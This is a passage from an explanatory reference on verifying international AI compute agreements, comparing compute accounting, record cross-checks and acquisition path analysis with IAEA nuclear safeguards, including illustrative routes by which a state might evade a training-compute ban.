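The verifier could cap the ratio of hardware FLOP to model FLOP. A cap of one would rule out repeated computation as an explanation for extra FLOP, but Baker and colleagues expect it would make training substantially less efficient. Inference normally involves no such repetition, so this check would be easier to apply to a data centre that only serves customers.

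The parties also have to agree on which work belongs in a declared total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends including repeated calculations, abandoned attempts, and the training of any "teacher" model whose outputs the developer used to train the final one, since a developer could otherwise get under a threshold by leaving these out. It would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, as well as the computation behind existing models and data that anyone can download for free.

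A total calculated under these rules would still be lower than the computation on the developer's chips, because exempt safety work also uses chip-hours. Casper and colleagues want developers to file itemised reports that justify each exemption. An inspector could use these reports to add the exempt work back before comparing the two figures.

Some of the site's work may not involve AI. Baker and colleagues suggest moving that work to other kinds of chip or developing separate checks for it. Until one of these happens, running a weather model could leave a large unexplained gap at a compliant site.

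A gap between declarations is a reason to ask questions, as in the nuclear system. Baker and colleagues propose first requesting clarification, then taking more samples at the suspect site. If doubt remained, the next steps might be more intrusive access and, in extreme cases, a demand that the operator switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. The researchers also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that a state cannot build up a serious violation out of many small ones.

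### When two records are really one

Krawec thinks the IAEA works because it compares sources. The agency checks a state's reports against its inspectors' measurements and other information, such as trade data and news. An AI inspectorate could likewise compare chips with power, purchases with inventories, and declared jobs with chip-hours.

The value of such a comparison depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose two estimates of the chips at a site each have a typical error of 10%. If the errors are unrelated, the two will typically differ by:

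√(10² + 10²) ≈ 14%

A difference of 30% would then deserve an explanation. But if an analyst calculated the number of chips from the power, the two estimates will agree even if both are wrong.

Public figures contain several of these false confirmations. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the chips would need over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.67 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI adds that a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips, which gives the same 1.3 kilowatts assumed in the opening section. The match does not test that assumption, because Epoch AI calculated the power from the chips' specifications, not from meter readings. Nvidia's sales also cannot confirm Epoch AI's count of Nvidia chips, because Epoch AI calculates that count from those sales.

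A verifier who assumes the wrong kind of chip will calculate the wrong number of chips from the power, as at Huawei's Horinger site. OpenAI has disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these into 103,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents, so the power per H100-equivalent fell from about 1.9 to 1.1 kilowatts as newer chips arrived. Applying the 2023 ratio to the 2025 capacity would have missed more than 700,000 H100-equivalents. Even with current figures, Epoch AI's 90% range for the end of 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million.

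| Comparison | What a mismatch could reveal | Errors are independent if | Errors are linked if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and power | Undeclared chips, or declared chips that are not there | Inspectors count serial numbers and read their own sealed meter | Somebody estimated the chips from the power |
| Purchases and inventory | Chips that went missing in transit or left without a record | Seller and buyer keep separate books and have no reason to collude | Both figures come from the seller's accounts |
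| Declared jobs and chip-hours | Secret work at a declared site | A cloud company bills by the hour and the developer logs its own jobs | One company owns the chips and writes both records |

The check in the last row works better in agreements with companies that rent chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own few of the chips they use, and the industry bills by the chip-hour, so a cloud provider's invoices give a second record of how much computing they bought. Google mostly runs its models on its own chips, which produces no invoices. Renting complicates the chip balance, however, because a chip that Microsoft owns and OpenAI uses could appear in both companies' declarations. Inspectors would have to count chips by owner and by user in separate columns.

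Spending records can also substitute for missing technical data. A developer that trains its model on answers bought from another company's model may not know how much computation produced them, but Casper and colleagues point out that the price is clear and auditable. They therefore want separate thresholds for cost and compute.

Customs records may offer a better test of purchases, because officials collect them independently of the chipmaker's accounts. Epoch AI began using them in October 2026 to estimate how the world's AI computing power is divided between countries. They do not cover chips that never cross a border, and smugglers may have falsified the records for chips that do.

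### Where the comparison with plutonium fails

The IAEA can express 80 kg of missing plutonium as a number of bombs, and the conversion rate stays roughly the same from year to year. Computation has no equivalent unit, so a gap of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is five times the limit in the strictest draft and 0.5% of the limit in the most permissive. As training methods improve, an accounting error that negotiators could accept when they sign would become dangerous even if it stayed the same size.

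The second difference is that copying a model takes almost no resources and leaves the original in place. Plutonium that goes to a secret workshop is missing from the plant, but an inventory of models would still balance however many copies somebody had made. Accounting can therefore help to detect the training of a forbidden model, but detecting its spread afterwards requires other evidence.

Doubtful results are also harder to correct for computation than for nuclear material. When the IAEA cannot explain a discrepancy, it can have the operator measure the whole stock again, though this is slow and expensive. Inspectors can recount chips, but they cannot remeasure last month's chip-hours and have only the records. An advantage over plutonium is that the records can be examined again when better tests exist. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the declared programs in secure storage for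 this purpose, which might deter a violation that takes years.

### What the combined records give away

Collecting all these records would reveal a great deal about the inspected states. According to the article in War on the Rocks, reports on chip use can show the pace of a laboratory's experiments and, through patterns of broken chips, how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite pictures and data on power use, hiring, publications and shipments, the reports could help a rival work out a developer's schedule or how fast a state could mobilise its chips in a crisis. If a monthly balance showed that half of a company's chips had moved from serving customers to one long job, its competitors would know to expect a new model.

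Some information about developers' computing capacity is already public. Epoch AI has estimated the capacity of five leading American developers from company disclosures, financial filings and analysts' reports, though its estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from one million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Developers' more valuable secrets are what their chips are doing and when, and compute accounting requires that information.

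The article proposes a design rule it calls *filterability*. Under this rule, the equipment and the institution should separate the answer to the compliance question from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The article accepts that nobody knows whether this would hold against a government determined to learn more. It also warns that better analysis helps inspectors detect violations but also helps spies exploit the data, so progress on one problem can worsen the other.

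Baker and colleagues suggest that automated tests should ideally report only whether a site complied. Stealing a large model's weights requires copying terabytes of data, but they caution that even kilobytes of extra detail could leak an algorithm or part of a user's data. Inspectors would read their meters on site under the owner's supervision, as IAEA inspectors do, and owners could open a random sample of the meters to look for hidden functions.

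Re-running declared work also requires storing customers' requests, some of which may contain medical records or state secrets. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the requests costs around 0.01% as much as processing them. To protect privacy, operators could delete the requests after a few days, keep them in the customer's own country, or store only a sample that the verifier picks from their hashes without seeing the contents. Each of these would limit the evidence the verifier could examine if a suspicion arose later.

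As another compromise, the IAEA's rules let a state ask for a special material balance area around a step that involves commercially sensitive information. Inspectors can measure what enters and leaves the area without studying the process inside, because any plutonium that goes in and does not come out must either still be there or be missing.

Inspectors would have no such assurance about a closed room of chips. As at a site with no records, they could only work out an upper limit on the computation inside, so the room would have to be small enough for that limit to be harmless. Again assuming 40% of peak speed, a state could keep about 79,000 H100s out of sight for a year without being able to break a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, but only 79 if the ban were at 10²⁴ FLOP.

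## Can the IAEA's analysis of routes to a bomb be adapted to AI?

A balance of plutonium or chips tests only the sites that a state has declared, so inspectors also have to decide where else to look. The IAEA cannot search everywhere, so it uses *acquisition path analysis*: it works out how a particular state could get the material for a bomb and places its checks along those routes.

### From a list of routes to a plan of inspections

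The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes how a team called a state evaluation group lists each state's technically plausible routes to weapons-usable material. A route is a chain of steps, some at declared sites and some in secret. Suppose a state has power reactors and a research reactor with a hot cell, a shielded room where staff handle radioactive objects by remote control. It could take used fuel from the power reactors, extract the plutonium in the hot cell, and turn it into metal in a secret workshop.

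The group then judges whether the state could carry out each step, and how long it would need to develop any equipment or skill it lacks. A route counts as plausible if the state could use it to acquire a *significant quantity* within five years, according to *IAEA Safeguards System*, a paper by Bytchkov and Cooley for a Russian-American dialogue of experts. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material that might be enough for a bomb, such as the 8 kg of plutonium mentioned earlier.

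Next, the group sets a *technical objective* for each step, which is something that inspectors should be able to detect, and chooses measures to meet it. For the route above, the plan might look like this:

| Step | Technical objective | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Take used fuel from a declared reactor | Detect missing fuel | Material accounts, inspections |
| Extract plutonium in the declared hot cell | Detect undeclared processing there | Checks of the building against its declared design, inspections |
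| Convert the plutonium to metal in a secret workshop | Detect undeclared conversion anywhere in the state | Open sources, and visits to other sites if the state has accepted them |

The group also ranks the objectives, and the ranking determines how often inspectors visit and how much they check. An objective ranks higher if it covers a short route, a route that relies on equipment the state already has, or several routes at once. For example, the same state might secretly put uranium into its research reactor to make plutonium, which it would then have to extract. An inspectorate that can detect plutonium extraction covers both routes.

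A route with several steps gives inspectors several chances to notice it. The IAEA's older inspection rules used 20%, 50% and 90% as low, medium and high probabilities of detection. Suppose that inspectors have a 20% chance of noticing each of the three steps in the table, and that these chances are independent. Then:

Chance of noticing at least one step = 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

At 50% for each step, the chance would be about 88%.

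### Why the IAEA plans state by state

Early IAEA inspections concentrated on individual facilities. From the late 1980s, the Safeguards Criteria set how often inspectors should visit each type of plant and what they should do there. These rules were based on study of how material could leave a plant, but they listed the inspectors' activities without the objectives. Inspectors could therefore complete the list without asking whether it still achieved its purpose.

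Secret sites caused a worse problem. Baker reports that the early system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments strengthened the rules considerably after the 1991 discovery of Iraq's program. In 1995 the IAEA's board stated that inspections should test whether declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

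Since 2001 the IAEA has also written *state-level approaches*, internal documents that each set out the objectives for one state and the measures for meeting them. By the end of 2019 it had written them for 132 of the 183 states with inspection agreements in force.

The full analysis applies only to states that have agreed to inspections of all their peaceful nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China, have instead offered the IAEA a choice of facilities to inspect. For these states, the IAEA examines only how material could leave the facilities it selects. An AI agreement that used the full method would therefore require the United States and China to accept a kind of scrutiny that neither has accepted for nuclear material.

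### The Pathfinder tool

Different groups can reach different conclusions from similar facts, so researchers have tried to standardise the analysis. The IAEA (2018) listed a way to calculate the frequency and intensity of inspections from performance targets among its most urgent research needs. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer tool, Pathfinder, that now does this.

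A state evaluation group uses Pathfinder to do the path analysis and to apply the IAEA's goals for how well inspections should cover each route. To meet those goals, the group sets a performance target for detecting each step. Pathfinder then calculates the minimum frequency and intensity of inspections and other checks that would meet the targets. The work is part of a wider project to make state-level approaches more consistent.

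Pathfinder should help groups with the same estimates reach similar plans, but it cannot correct a bad estimate of how long a step takes. If one group thinks a state needs four years to build a secret reprocessing plant and another thinks it needs six, they will still disagree about whether the route is plausible.

### Objections to the method, and the IAEA's replies

For the European Union's Joint Research Centre, Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016) reviewed the proposed methods and the historical evidence. They found that estimates of how long a route takes can be very uncertain and open to bias, which could make inspections less effective and less efficient. Using algorithms instead of human judgement was also contentious, and they wanted evidence before anyone settled the matter. Their review appeared a decade before the Pathfinder paper, so it does not assess that tool.

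Bytchkov and Cooley add that outsiders cannot check the results. A state cannot read the approach the IAEA has written for it, and nobody has independently assessed whether these approaches work. Bytchkov and Cooley recommend that the IAEA compare the approaches across states to see whether it sets objectives consistently.

Some governments worried that the IAEA would treat states differently for political reasons. Several asked for explanations at a board meeting in September 2013, and the IAEA held six technical meetings with member states before publishing its 2014 reply. It gave four main answers:

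- The analysis considers what a state could do technically, and does not judge whether it intends to build a bomb.
- Only six factors specific to a state can affect its inspections. They include its type of agreement, its nuclear industry and its cooperation with the IAEA, and they exclude politics.
- Every state with the same type of agreement goes through the same process, and a committee reviews each new approach.
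- The method gives inspectors no new powers, and its purpose is not to move inspections from one group of states to another.

These answers address the charge of political bias better than the charge of unreliable estimates. Even on bias, they leave room for dispute, because someone at the IAEA still has to judge how cooperative a state has been. The claim about intentions is also hard to separate entirely from the ranking. *Developing a Tool for Acquisition Path Analysis and Strategy (TAPAS)* (2018), an earlier proposal for software, describes a list of routes ranked by how attractive they are to the state. Such a list does not imply that the state wants a bomb, but it requires a guess about which route the state would choose if it did.

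Publishing the approaches would make them easier to challenge, but it would also show a cheating state which steps the inspectors check least. Bytchkov and Cooley accept that the IAEA has to keep some information confidential, and ask mainly for more detailed reports to its member states.

An AI inspectorate would face a stronger version of the same complaint about unequal treatment. If it planned inspections by capability, most would fall on the few countries with the most chips, which would also have the most power to refuse.

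### What researchers have carried over to AI

Researchers have already considered using the method outside the IAEA's own work. *Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification*, by Allen, Dreicer and colleagues, describes a November 2014 exercise meant to test whether state-level planning, with path analysis at its centre, could help verify arms control agreements.

Krawec makes the widest comparison for AI. For each of her 24 IAEA tools, she rated a possible AI equivalent on its technical complexity, whether it needs cooperation between countries, who would be willing to introduce it, and how soon they could. She discusses three in detail, including the open-source database and the hardware inventory described earlier.

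The third is voluntary reporting. States can tell the IAEA about things their agreements do not cover, such as some exports of uranium ore concentrate, and can report monthly or quarterly instead of once a year. Krawec suggests AI developers could publish incident reports, detailed results of attempts to make their models misbehave, and news of outside audits. Many already publish *system cards*, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. She rates the feasibility of a wider scheme as medium because it depends on companies' willingness. She suggests governments could encourage them by warning of new laws. Such reports would give inspectors more to compare with other evidence, but a developer with something to hide could leave it out.

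Baker and colleagues built their four subgoals on the IAEA's tests of correctness and completeness. The completeness test is still controversial in the nuclear field. *IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues, 2019) reports renewed challenges to the IAEA's right to verify that declarations are complete, more than twenty years after its board affirmed that right. They want the IAEA and its member states to rebut baseless challenges. An AI agreement could avoid some of this dispute by stating that inspectors may look for undeclared chips and sites.

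Nobody appears to have published a full acquisition path analysis for AI. The closest work, including the three-part scheme by Koopmanschap and Barten, covers only chips. In an appendix on verifying AI chip accounting, Baker considers how inspectors could detect three kinds of evasion: getting advanced chips to undeclared locations, hosting them there, and tampering with chips at known locations.

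### Five illustrative routes

*Standardizing Acquisition Path Analysis*, a study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, divides the routes to a bomb into broad types: diverting declared material, misusing a declared facility, making material in a secret facility, importing it illegally, and combinations of these. The following table is this reference's own attempt at a similarly broad division for AI, and it is illustrative rather than complete.

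The state in the opening section declares 20,000 H100s and says it uses them only to serve customers. Suppose an agreement forbids it from having a model as capable as those that a 10²⁶ FLOP training run produces today.

| Route | Layers crossed | Signatures met | Help from chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared run at a declared site | Chips, facilities, training runs, data, weights | Rhythm of the power draw, chip-hours that the declared work does not explain, staff who know | Good: inspectors know where the chips are and can monitor them |
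| Undeclared site | Chips, facilities, training runs, data, weights | Purchases, chips missing from the accounts, cooling equipment, electricity use, builders and staff | Good for chips tracked from the factory, poor for older ones |
| Rented foreign computing | Training runs, data, weights, and another country's chips and facilities | Invoices, the cloud company's customer records, large transfers of data | Partial: the chips are where they should be, but the customer may be unknown |
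| Transferred weights | Weights, deployments | A large file transfer, insiders, the model's answers if outsiders can query it | Almost none |
| Further training of an open-weight model | Weights, data, a small training run, deployments | Purchases of specialised data, staff, a few chips in use | Almost none |

The first route would take the state about 145 days if it used all its chips (2.9 million chip-days ÷ 20,000 chips). The IAEA similarly bases its timetable on how quickly a state could turn diverted material into a weapon. It aims to detect a sudden diversion within a month for plutonium that is ready to use, three months for plutonium still in used fuel, and a year for material that needs much more processing. Inspectors who visited the AI site every three months would arrive at least once during a 145-day run. Under the strictest proposed ban, at 10²⁴ FLOP, a forbidden run would take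 only a day and a half, so inspectors would have to rely on continuous records.

On the second route, the state must obtain the chips, find a building and power for them, hire staff and then train the model. This route has the most steps, so it gives a verifier the most chances to detect it. The weak point is still the stock of chips sold before tracking began.

Rented computing resembles the service that enrichment plants sell to foreign power companies, which send uranium and get it back enriched. Enriched uranium returns in a container that inspectors can weigh, whereas a trained model can return over a cable. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, renting enough H100s for 10²⁶ FLOP would cost:

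2.9 million chip-days × 24 hours × $2 ≈ $139 million

The cloud company would notice a bill of that size, though it might not know who was behind the customer. Counting chips would not reveal the run, because the company could declare all its chips correctly. An agreement would have to require cloud companies to check who their large customers are, and it would have to specify whether the country with the chips or the country with the customer must declare the run.

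In the fourth route, the recipient does no training because another state or a thief supplies the finished weights. The recipient could run them on as few as 13 H100s, so even a perfect record of every large cluster would not reveal this route. If inspectors have a 20% chance of detecting each step, they would detect this one-step route 20% of the time and a three-step route 49% of the time.

The last route starts with a model that its developer has published. Suppose the state needs 10²³ FLOP of further training, the limit on post-training in the draft by Scher and colleagues. That takes 2,900 chip-days, or 100 H100s for a month. A site of that size has no distinctive signature from outside. Sixteen H100s, which the same draft would leave unmonitored, could do the work in six months. This route is open only if some published model is already close to the forbidden ability, so it matters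 less for the most advanced abilities than for those that have been available for a few years.

By the IAEA's criteria, chip controls would rank high because they cover the first two routes and part of the third. The last two routes would rank high because they are the shortest. However, the IAEA also considers how well it can address an objective, and an AI inspectorate could do little about these two routes by counting chips.

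Verification would have to start before the weights leave the developer. An agreement could require developers to guard the weights closely, and inspectors could test the guards, locks and network controls. Publishing a model's weights is easy to detect but impossible to reverse, so the parties would have to agree on tests that an open-weight model must pass before publication.

The AI routes also differ from the nuclear ones in where they converge. Both nuclear routes described above involve extracting plutonium from irradiated material, which takes shielding, chemical equipment and people who know how to use it. The AI routes all end with a file of weights, which is the hardest stage for inspectors to see.

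### What fails to carry over

For the IAEA, a nuclear route is complete when the state has a significant quantity of nuclear material. AI has no accepted equivalent, and without one an analyst cannot say how long a route is. Training compute is the obvious substitute, and it works for the first three routes, which all involve a large training run. It fails for stolen weights, because the state that receives them has used no training compute itself.

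Quantity also means something different for model weights than for plutonium. Sixteen kilograms of plutonium is enough for two bombs, but a second copy of the weights gives its owner nothing new unless the owner has chips to run it on. An analyst would therefore have to consider the model and the chips together. A state with few chips might not be able to do much with a model that would be dangerous in a state with many.

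A second problem is that the end points for AI would change over time. The IAEA's analysis stops at material suitable for a weapon and leaves out the weapon's design. Inspectors can measure the physical properties that make material suitable, and those properties do not change. The dangerous abilities of AI models are harder to list in advance, and an ability that alarms governments now may be common in three years. An inspectorate might need several end points, such as the ability to find security holes or help make a pathogen, each with its own list of routes.

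The routes also shorten as training methods improve. Under the IAEA's five-year test, and with today's methods, a state would need about 1,600 H100s to have a plausible route of its own to a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP:

2.9 million chip-days ÷ (5 × 365 days) ≈ 1,600 chips

If better methods cut the computation to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the state could wait four years and then train for one. It would need far fewer chips:

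2.9 million chip-days ÷ 3⁴ ÷ 365 days ≈ 100 chips

This assumes that the better methods become public and work at small scale, which is uncertain. But it shows how much a path analysis would depend on a forecast of research progress. The IAEA has a milder version of this problem, since states build new plants and learn new skills. Bytchkov and Cooley note that the agency, in its updated guidance, tells evaluation groups to consider whether their path analysis is still valid when they report on a state. An AI inspectorate would probably have to recheck its analysis whenever a developer published a much better method.

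The five-year test also determines which routes deserve attention, and for AI it might exclude almost none. At the $35,000 per chip used earlier, 100 H100s cost about $3.5 million, which nearly every government and many companies and universities could afford.
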